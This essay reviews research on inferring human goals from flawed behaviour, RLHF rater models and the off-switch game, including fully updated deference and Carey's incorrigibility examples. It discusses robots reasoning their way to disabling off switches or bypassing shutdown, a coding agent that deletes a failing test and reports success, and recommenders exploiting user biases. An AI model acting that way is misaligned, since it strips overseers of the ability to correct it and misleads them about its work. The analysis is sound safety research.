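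*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which labels from a weak teacher draw out what a strong student's earlier training has prepared it to represent. In this account, the student learns the teacher's task while keeping its knowledge of other tasks, which the specialised teacher never had. The student surpasses the teacher in this broader sense, but the teacher's errors still limit how well it can learn the task itself.

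According to *Trust Functions* (2026), models taught by weak teachers still perform worse than models trained on correct answers, and recent theory attributes part of this gap to systematic mistakes that students inherit. The paper uses the teacher's internal activity to learn which of its labels to trust, and describes the result as nearly lossless. This method is more discriminating than the confidence term because it weights each judgement by how likely it is to be right. It would be difficult to apply to human teachers, since a training system has no comparable access to what happens in a person's head. The system would have to rely on signs such as the person's stated confidence, the time they took or their record on similar cases.

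### People and AI deciding together

Experiments on joint decisions by people and AI partly test when a system would be right to discount human judgement. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

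The average combines losses and gains. When the AI alone was better than the people alone, adding people lowered performance by about 0.54 standard deviations from the AI's level. When the people were better, adding the AI raised performance by about 0.46 standard deviations from the people's level. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The losses occurred mainly when the task was to choose between fixed options, and results were better when people and AI created something, such as a text or an image.

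For the hotel reviews, a system that ignored people would have been more accurate than the combination of people and AI. When the AI and a person disagree, the odds are about 2.2 to 1 that the AI is right, assuming that real and fake reviews are equally common and the errors are independent. Ignoring people would have reduced accuracy on the birds by 17 percentage points.

Human judgements may contain useful information even when the joint result is poor. In nearly all of these experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. People who trust the AI at the wrong times can do worse than the AI even if they have information that it lacks. The 55% for hotel reviews suggests that people had little to add there, but the 69% by itself could equally result from good judgements being combined badly.

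The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and newer models might leave people with less to contribute. But the 2026 study by Shi and colleagues suggests that people still had something to add, because the human committees were right on many questions that the model got wrong. The study kept the human and machine answers separate, so nobody could misuse the AI's advice. Pooling three people's answers should also have removed some of the individual inconsistency that Goldberg's formulas removed. The remaining difficulty was to recognise when the committee was right and the model was wrong.

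## Inferring what people want from flawed choices

Goldberg could compare his psychologists' ratings with the patients' diagnoses. No such record exists for what a person wants, so a system designed to serve people's goals has to infer them from what people do and say. Because people often act against their own goals, the system also has to decide how much of their behaviour to attribute to error.

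### From behaviour to goals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward and a program learns behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the program observes behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. If a driver always slows down well before she reaches a cyclist, the program might infer that she places a high value on cyclists' safety. It could then use the inferred reward to work out how to drive on an unfamiliar type of road, perhaps better than she would, whereas a program that merely copied her would have no example to follow.

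Inferring a person's reward from their behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward leads to the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common assumptions. The first is that people act optimally. The second is that they are noisily rational, so they are more likely to take an action the more total future reward it can lead to. The third is that they maximise their reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. Under all three, people pursue their reward and depart from the best course only at random.

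Human error creates uncertainty about the reward that is harder to remove than some other kinds. Not knowing whether every reward should be doubled, for example, is harmless because doubling them leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Many other uncertainties can be resolved by watching someone who always chooses optimally in enough different environments.

### A dieter who eats cake

Suppose a woman has decided to eat less sugar. On ten days she orders lunch the day before and picks salad eight times and cake twice. On another ten she chooses at the counter and picks cake eight times and salad twice.

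A program that uses the noisily rational formula, with one fixed value for salad and one for cake, can interpret a choice of cake only as a slip or as a sign that she prefers cake. It infers from the lunches she orders in advance that she prefers salad and slipped twice, and from her choices at the counter that she prefers cake. If it uses all 20 choices, ten salads and ten cakes, it infers that she has no preference and chooses at random. Changing β doesn't help, because β sets how often she slips but not when.

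*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds a model of temptation. It uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay before the reward arrives and k measures the person's impatience. Suppose k is 1 and d is in days, and that cake is worth 6 to the dieter as soon as she eats it, while salad is worth 11 a day later, when she feels healthier.

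| When she chooses | Value of cake | Value of salad |
|---|---|---|
| At the counter | 6 | 11/2 = 5.5 |
| The day before | 6/2 = 3 | 11/3 ≈ 3.7 |

With β at 0.4, the model predicts that she takes the cake 78% of the time at the counter and orders the salad 84% of the time the day before. It makes her 20 choices about 44 times as probable as coin tosses would. Some of that advantage comes from having more numbers to adjust, but the model also describes her differently. In this model, she values salad more than cake, and her cake choices are errors that occur when cake is within reach. A program using this model could help her by asking for her order a day early.

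Evans and colleagues tested their model on a simulated agent that walks around a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. In two of three episodes, the agent went to the doughnut shop. In the other, it took a long detour to the café that avoided passing the shop. A program without a model of temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. Their model, which accounts for temptation, interprets the detour as deliberate avoidance and gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café.

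Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% agreed that the agent prefers the café. This is weak support, because the margin of error is about 14 percentage points if each person gave one answer. The results were clearer in another experiment, in which 120 participants first saw the agent go to the café twice. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Participants who had not seen those visits more often suggested other causes, such as the agent not knowing that a nearer shop was open, and the model also ranked these explanations highly. The experiments show that the model interprets behaviour somewhat as people do, but not that either interpretation is correct.

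### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

The temptation model counts the cakes as errors because its designers decided that delay distorts what a person values. The dieter's choices fit the opposite explanation equally well. Perhaps she really prefers cake, and ordering a day ahead makes her give too much weight to what other people think she should eat.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour π and any reward R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. More data would not help, because the theorem holds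 even when the observer knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation.

The dieter's behaviour, for instance, is compatible with three absurd explanations:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just happens to produce these choices.
- She wants exactly what she does on every occasion, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants the opposite of what she does on every occasion, and her planner always picks the worst option by her own standards.

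When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this preference fails here. Any explanation contains a planner and a reward, and running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The absurd explanations each add only a few lines to that description, so they are close to the minimum length.

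A sensible explanation has to contain more information, because it specifies which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include such details. As part of their evidence that people supply some of this information themselves, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

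Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Another part of the result does not depend on that step. If a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward, and reversing them adds only two minus signs. So in any ordinary language, simplicity cannot distinguish the dieter's goal from its exact opposite.

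An assistant cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier proof that, if the observer assumes nothing about the planner, every course of action is very bad under some possible reward. Under that reward, it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any course of action under any reward.

People nevertheless infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*, and observation alone cannot supply them. Asking the dieter doesn't remove the need for them, because her statement "I regret the cake" is also behaviour, and an observer has to assume that she is sincere and understands herself. Most people would accept that assumption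 in her case. The theorem rules out learning goals without assumptions, but leaves open how much an observer could learn with a few modest ones.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

*Resource-rational* accounts are one source of such assumptions. They explain biases as sensible ways of using limited time, memory and attention. A hurried doctor, for example, may skip the least promising corner of an X-ray. If reading the whole menu would improve the dieter's lunch by 0.5 on average but lose her time worth 2, she is better off taking the first acceptable dish. A program that accounted for this would not infer that she dislikes the dishes further down.

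*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends constraining models of human decisions by assuming resource rationality, which means that people choose as well as their limited time and thinking allow. The alternative of listing known biases would leave out those that psychologists haven't discovered yet. The constraint would also make it implausible to explain a choice by saying that someone reliably picks the option they want least. Limits on thinking can't explain that pattern, because finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best.

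Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful. Researchers could perhaps redefine many biases as optimal in the environments where humans evolved, but this appears extremely difficult. It would also mean assuming that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which Armstrong and Mindermann reject. A taste for sugar may have helped the dieter's ancestors survive, but a program can't infer from this whether she wants the cake.

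Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs behaviour. To get around the theorem, they made two kinds of assumption. In every version, they assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. They also gave one version the person's reward on some tasks, and started another as an optimal planner and adjusted it from there, assuming that people are close to optimal.

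Shah and colleagues simulated 12 demonstrators moving around mazes of 14 by 14 squares. In each maze, seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half also acted with random noise. Each program inferred the rewards from the demonstrator's behaviour. The researchers then computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured the share of the maximum possible true reward that this plan earned.

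| How the program treated the demonstrator | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisily rational behaviour | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the theorem's practical effect. The program without the starting point predicted more of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new mazes (72.4%) than the version that began as an optimal planner (63.6%), but it inferred goals that were almost useless.

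Learning the biases also had a drawback, because all the programs in the table used a neural network, which plans only approximately. Shah and colleagues also tested a conventional program that planned exactly and assumed an optimal demonstrator. It beat both successful learning methods on all five kinds of biased demonstrator when the demonstrators acted without random noise. In these mazes, a demonstrator who plans badly may still end up on the best square, and the program can then infer the goal from that final position. With noisy demonstrators, the exact program sometimes earned less than 9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, systems will need a mixture of learned behaviour and built-in knowledge of human biases.

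### When mistakes reveal more than good decisions

A system that models a bias correctly can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan show this in *Human irrationality* by simulating people with eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. A program given the exact bias used up to 30 steps of behaviour to compute the probability of each reward. For seven of the eight kinds, at least one strength of bias led to better inferences than perfect rationality did.

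They found the same effect with a simulated driver who had to merge into traffic and had one of four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four rewards led to much the same manoeuvre. The program typically gave the true reward a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise would merge normally. The probability of the true reward then rose to about 50%. (Both percentages are geometric means, calculated from the published log losses.)

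Random slips can be informative too. A perfect chooser who values cake at 6 takes it every time, whether she values salad at 5 or 1. A noisily rational chooser with β at 1 takes the cake 73% of the time when she values salad at 5 and 99% of the time when she values it at 1, so a program that knows β can infer how much she prefers cake from how often she takes it.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that people's preferences are easier to identify from yes-or-no decisions when those decisions are more uncertain. A doctor who treats obvious infections and sends obviously healthy people home reveals little about how she weighs the risks. But if she starts treatment whenever the probability of infection exceeds 20%, she evidently considers a missed infection four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The paper also proves that a program can identify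 preferences exactly even from people who decide imperfectly.

### The cost of a wrong human model

These gains depend on modelling the mistakes correctly. When Chan and colleagues' program treated biased people as noisily rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a small reward because she cannot see a larger one further away. The program infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more to her than the small one.

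The program usually did better than under the noisily rational assumption, even when its model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or the wrong form of short-sightedness. The people were all simulated, because researchers cannot look up a real person's true reward to check an inference.

A program that assumes the wrong bias can misread what a person wants. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline, probably because people underestimate how long work takes. If a program instead attributed her behaviour to a strong preference for immediate rewards, it might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

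Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the human model causes a large error in the inferred reward. They consider people who choose from a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any data and any assumed model, they construct a hypothetical person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's. The observed actions are the most likely ones for this person, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

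The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. She might turn the wheel by 10.3 degrees unusually often, for example, but show no such tendency at 10.2 or 10.4. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, and they prove a more reassuring result for people whose choices depend on their reward in a regular way:

E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c)·E[KL(π*‖π̂)]

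Here θ* is the list of numbers that describes the true reward, and θ̂ is the inferred version. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, now between the person's actual choice probabilities π* and the assumed ones π̂, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the fit to an observed choice worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. Halving the average error in the human model halves the upper limit on the squared error in the inferred reward.

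The regularity condition, strong log-concavity, roughly requires that once an action becomes less likely as the reward for something rises, it never becomes more likely again as that reward rises further. Someone who foresees temptation could violate it. With a mild taste for cake, the dieter takes the short street past the bakery to the salad bar. With a stronger taste, she takes a detour to avoid the bakery. With an overwhelming taste, she takes the short street again, this time to the bakery. Dragan says in a talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, that the condition is probably not true of human behaviour, "but almost".

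Hong and colleagues also tested inference in simple grid environments and a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated biases and data from real people. Small errors in the model of human behavior did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. But a small error in the reward can still do a lot of damage if a system later acts in an environment that magnifies it, and their theorem does not limit that damage.

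Skalse and Abate ask which errors in a model of human behavior are harmless even when a program has unlimited data. By one of their standards, an inferred reward is good enough if it ranks all courses of action in the same order as the true reward. Suppose a model would meet this standard if it were correct. They prove that an error in it is then harmless if and only if the person behaves as the model would predict for some other reward with the same ranking.

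A program that assumes the wrong β, the amount of noise in a person's choices, can still learn how that person ranks their options. Choices depend only on the ratio of an option's value to the noise, U(a)/β, so a wrong β stretches or shrinks the inferred values but keeps their order. Temptation can lead the program to the wrong ranking. A dieter tempted at the counter behaves like a noisily rational person who prefers cake, so further observations there only make the program more confident in its mistake. A β that is wrong by a factor of ten leaves the ranking intact, while a slight bias can reverse a close one, so the size of the model's error is a poor guide to how much it distorts the ranking. With limited data, however, a wrong β still makes the program give people's choices too much or too little weight.

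### Raters who disagree

RLHF usually relies on the same model of human error, in the form of the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the noisily rational formula for two options:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)/β) / (exp(r(A)/β) + exp(r(B)/β))

Here r is the score the reward model gives to an output. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Dragan calls this model of people "completely wrong" in *Optimized Misalignment*, though she grants it can be useful.

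Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question about a painkiller. Seventy prefer a short answer, and thirty prefer a longer one that warns against combining the drug with a common blood thinner. With β at 1, the formula fits these votes best if the short answer scores higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. This treats everyone as sharing a preference for the short answer and departing from it at random 30% of the time. Yet the thirty may be the people who take the blood thinner. Their votes narrow the gap between the scores, but the reward model retains nothing about who they were or why they disagreed, so further training favours the short answer for everyone.

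Asking each rater the same question twice would help distinguish error from disagreement. If all raters shared one preference but slipped 30% of the time, only 58% would give the same answer both times (0.7² + 0.3²). If they formed two groups with firm preferences, nearly all would repeat their answer.

Designers can keep this information by giving a reward model the rater's identity or circumstances as an input, so that it learns separate scores for different people. The model can also predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating that raters disagree. Before answering, an assistant that used either method could ask whether the user takes a blood thinner. But individual scores require enough data about each person, as did the chess models adapted to single players.

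Separate scores do not settle whose score should count when one output has to serve everybody. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises the usual practice of pooling people's preferences for overlooking conflicts between their values. It proposes that the people affected instead negotiate the standards an AI system follows in a particular role.

Raters can also agree with one another and be mistaken about what they are rating. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass. Raters who see only the report give it a high score. A system that takes the score at face value learns that people like agents that delete tests. If it also models what the raters believed, it can interpret the same score as evidence that they want working code. The rating then depends on the value of what the rater thinks happened:

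rating = value of the believed outcome + random slip

The method needs a good model of raters' beliefs, and it cannot recover a preference between two outcomes if raters never notice the difference between them. Large language models might help to represent those beliefs. For example, researchers could adapt one to imitate raters and use its internal activity as a stand-in for what the raters think. This is still only a proposal, but Dragan also hopes that what large models have learned about human behaviour will help with the problem. Base models may be a better starting point than the assistants developers make from them, because they predicted people's behaviour in repeated bargaining more accurately.

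### Using knowledge of people's mistakes against them

A program that has learned that the dieter buys cake whenever she sees it could help her avoid the bakery or sell her more cake. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that an AI system's knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than its knowledge of their values. A system that has learned only what people value has to offer them something worthwhile to achieve its goal, whereas one that has learned only their irrationalities can achieve it only by exploiting those irrationalities. Gorman and Armstrong would therefore rather have AI systems learn values directly than learn biases first and deduce values from behaviour.

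They illustrate the argument with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and earns a point if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that relate to the user's preferences, such as its genre, and five that relate to irrational habits, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes a video is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and Δ_p how far it is from the user's weaknesses. The benefit to the user is 10 − 100·Δ_R², compared with 0 for doing something else, so it depends only on preferences.

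For example, a video with Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.6 benefits the user by 5, but she finishes it only 52% of the time. Another video, with Δ_R² = 0.2 and Δ_p² = 0.05, harms her by 10, and she finishes it 78% of the time. A recommender rewarded for finished videos will choose the second.

Across 150 simulated users, a recommender with information about both preferences and weaknesses got users to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off, with an average benefit of −2.4. One that always chose the video the user would like best got users to finish only 46%, but gave them an average benefit of about +3. Recommenders that started with information about only preferences or only weaknesses were equally successful at getting videos watched, but users fared better with the one that started with their preferences, at least initially.

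The simulation supports the claim that a bias model is dangerous in a system with the wrong objective. It gives less support for withholding such models from AI systems, because the recommender that started with only users' preferences became worse for them as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched, and even the one that started with no knowledge moved towards the same −2.4. A program that tried to serve the dieter by watching her at the counter would also need a model of temptation, because without one it would conclude that she wants cake.

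## The off-switch game: when a machine should overrule a person

Even a program that has learned a lot about a person's goals and mistakes has to decide what to do when she tells it to stop. The program may have misunderstood what she wants, or she may be making a mistake. The standard mathematical treatment is *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, which models the decision as a game between a person and a robot with an off switch.

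"The Off-Switch Game" starts from a problem with robots that have a fixed objective. A robot that someone has switched off can't achieve anything, or, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that plans well enough therefore has a reason to disable its switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. The paper then works out when a robot would instead have a reason to leave the switch alone.

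### The robot's three options

The robot is considering a single action, which is worth U to the person. U is negative if the action would harm her. The robot's only goal is her benefit, but it doesn't know U and has only a probability for each possible value. It has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to intervene. This is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs.
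- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can ask, meaning that it announces the action and waits while she either lets it go ahead or presses the switch.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her. Asking then yields U if she approves and 0 if she presses the switch, so it is worth E[π(U)U] on average. The robot's incentive to ask is the difference between this and the better of the other two options:

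Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the person is perfectly rational and approves the action exactly when U is at least 0. Asking then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. This result is always at least as high as both U and 0, so its average is at least as high as both E[U] and 0, and Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes. Δ is positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

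Now suppose the robot treats the person's answer as random, so that she approves with probability p regardless of what the action is worth. Asking her is then worth p × E[U]. If E[U] is positive, this is at most the E[U] the robot would get by acting at once. If E[U] is negative, it is at most the 0 the robot would get by switching itself off. Asking is therefore never worth more than the best alternative, and it is worth as much only if her answer is certain to match the robot's own choice or the action is worth exactly 0 on average.

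In the game, a robot treats a person's judgement as noise when, in its model, her pressing the switch has nothing to do with whether the action is good. The robot may still know precisely how often she presses it. *The Off-Switch Game* compares such a press to a lightning strike. A robot with this model would have a reason to guard against her pressing the switch, much as people fit lightning conductors.

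### A worked example

A gardening robot is about to cut back an overgrown hedge. It estimates an 80% chance that the owner would like the result, which would be worth 4 to her, and a 20% chance that she wants the hedge left alone for nesting birds, in which case cutting it would be worth −6. The expected value of cutting it now is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6, or 2.0.

If the owner is a perfect judge, asking her is worth 0.8 × 4, or 3.2, because she stops every bad cut. If she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, perhaps because she is busy and mishears the question, asking is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 6, or 2.32. Deciding with a weighted coin that has an 80% chance of landing on "approve" is worth 0.8 × 2.0, or 1.6.

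Then the robot watches her trim the other hedges and becomes 95% sure that she would like this one cut too.

| What the robot does | Value when 80% sure | Value when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Asks a perfect judge | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Asks a judge who errs 20% of the time | 2.32 | 2.98 |
| Asks a coin that approves 80% of the time | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The owner is as good a judge as before, but the robot now does better by not asking her. Over 100 decisions made when the robot is 80% confident, she would wrongly stop 16 good cuts, for a loss of 64, and rightly stop 16 bad ones, preventing a loss of 96. When the robot is 95% confident, she would wrongly stop 19 good cuts, for a loss of 76, and rightly stop only 4 bad ones, preventing a loss of 24.

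Asking is worthwhile as long as the person's error rate is no higher than L/(G + L), where G is the expected gain from good cuts and L is the expected loss from bad ones. At 80% confidence, this limit is 1.2/4.4, or about 27%. At 95%, it is 0.3/4.1, or about 7%.

A person's overall error rate isn't always enough to decide whether a robot should ask her or act on its own. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a rule that covers any beliefs and any pattern of errors, including cases where the person judges good and bad actions with different reliability. In effect, the robot should ask when the losses she would prevent exceed the gains she would block. Suppose two owners are each right 80% of the time, and the robot is 80% sure that a cut is good. One owner approves everything, so asking her is worth 2.0, the same as not asking. The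 other stops every bad cut but also a quarter of the good ones, and asking her is worth 2.4.

*The Off-Switch Game* itself assumes a noisily rational person, who errs less often when more is at stake. For the hedge, asking pays as long as β, the size of her slips, is below about 4.6 when the robot is 80% sure, and below about 1.6 when it is 95% sure. The paper also derives a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

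Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to approve as the action becomes more valuable, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what her judgement adds, and the second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overrode it at random. The first term is zero if her answers have nothing to do with U (π′ is 0) or if the robot has no doubts left (σ² is 0). A robot can therefore lose its reason to ask her by becoming certain, even if it doesn't think her judgement is poor.

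Sometimes a machine should overrule a person. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

In the paper's calculations, a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. If they exaggerate its uncertainty, it asks more often but achieves less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

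### Obedience to people who err

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders. In each round she orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Her preferences are weights on features of the actions, such as how much light a trimmed hedge lets in.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct, the best robot acts on its average estimate of these weights given all her orders so far. On average, it never does worse than a robot that obeys every order, and it does better if she sometimes errs, though it must sometimes disobey to do so. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. If she errs more often, its advantage is eventually larger, but it takes longer to learn because her orders are weaker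 evidence. Goldberg's formulas similarly outperformed the psychologists they imitated.

The proof requires that the robot's model include everything the person cares about. Suppose the gardening robot's model covers only light and working time, and assumes that the owner wants more light and less work. She orders it to trim the back hedge because birds are nesting in the front one, even though trimming the back hedge takes longer and lets in less light. No preferences the robot can represent would make this the best order, so the robot concludes that she made a mistake and trims the front hedge. Her order is good evidence about what she wants, but the robot treats it as noise because its model leaves out her concern for the birds.

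In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots whose models lacked some of the features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant features added to their models were more obedient than necessary, but eventually gained the full advantage over an always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

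Milli and colleagues also propose a warning sign that a robot's model is missing something. One of their robots uses the weights that make the person's orders most probable. Some set of weights can easily explain a single order, so the robot should agree with almost any order when it considers that order alone. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something. In their test, the robot obeyed its first ten orders while it ran this check, and kept obeying permanently if it failed the check. It did better than the robot without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

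### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that if the robot had other sources, it might have an incentive to disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky has turned this possibility into a general objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference.

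In the hedge example, suppose the robot could ignore the owner's objection and learn for certain what she wants by watching how she treats the birds for a week. It would then cut the hedge only if she would like the result, which is worth 3.2 on average. This is the same as the value of asking a perfect judge, and more than the 2.32 from asking an owner who errs 20% of the time. After the week, the robot has no further reason to ask her. If it can foresee this, it also has a reason to resist being switched off now, because that would prevent it from learning what she wants and acting on it.

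If the robot learns what the owner wants, this may do her little harm. The objection concerns robots that learn the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a machine that has three equally likely theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. This is strong evidence against blue paperclips, but it doesn't show which of the other two theories is right.

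By its own calculation, the machine does best if it refuses to be switched off, finds out which theory is correct and then acts on it. If it had to choose between two theories now, it would be right only half the time, so it might do better to let people switch it off and pursue their own goals, as long as they would achieve at least half of what the correct theory makes possible. If it had to choose among a million, the case for letting them do so would look much stronger.

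All three theories are absurd, and the machine cannot learn this from anything it observes, because its designers' rule for inferring human goals allows no others. It would keep studying people closely, since their behaviour helps it choose between red paperclips and yellow staples. But it could not interpret the programmer's panic as evidence that all three theories are wrong. Designers want an off switch for this kind of failure.

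### Errors in the robot's own design

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives numerical examples of such failures. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, another name for an *assistance game*. In an assistance game, a machine tries to serve a person's goals, which it doesn't know at the start but learns about from her behaviour. The off-switch game is a simple case.

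Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value and tells the robot what to do. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, so that the robot calculates +54 where it should calculate −50. A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever she says, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. There is therefore a 5% chance that the robot has the error and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, since no result is better than 2, so the average is negative however well the person plays.

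An off switch changes nothing if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot would wrongly calculate that shutting down means getting 0 instead of 2 or 54.

Carey then supposes that programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The person can now order the safe action and, if the robot takes the risky one instead, shut it down before it does any harm. This yields a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. However, a faulty robot will bypass the point where the person can give the command if it can find a way to do so.

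Carey considers two further remedies, and neither is reliable. A large reward for shutting down removes the motive for evasion, but then even a robot without the error shuts down and achieves nothing. The other, *utility indifference*, gives a robot that shuts down the reward it would have expected from carrying on. This works if evading the switch would leave the robot even slightly worse off, but fails if evasion brings a small benefit, for instance because the robot could use the switch's parts for something else.

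This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume that the robot draws correct conclusions from what it observes. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when that assumption is false. The warning sign that Milli and colleagues propose also misses some of these cases. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat a good action and a bad action as the same one. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the check and from then on always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would never shut down again.

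The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this kind of disobedience is a feature (Milli and colleagues) or a bug (Carey), but the two papers are less opposed than that suggests. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. Carey does not reject assistance games, but wants to add a small shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify and works even if much of the rest of the system is faulty. The system would also need no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks it feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework, but did not build one. According to the review *Human Control* (2023), no algorithm had yet given a system an incentive to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples.

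### Replies from the assistance-game side

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, answered the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He argues that a machine which can still learn something will behave cautiously and ask permission. Continuing to watch people is an action that may do harm, for example if the machine is blocking the railway tracks. Unless watching is guaranteed to be harmless, the off-switch game's reasoning applies to it too, and the machine should let people stop it.

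That reply depends on the person being a very good judge. Given the gains and losses in the hedge example, a robot that is 95% sure its watching is harmless would do better not to ask an owner who errs 20% of the time. Yudkowsky objects for a different reason. He says a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects further evidence to resolve its remaining doubts, and that it can predict this moment and defend itself in advance.

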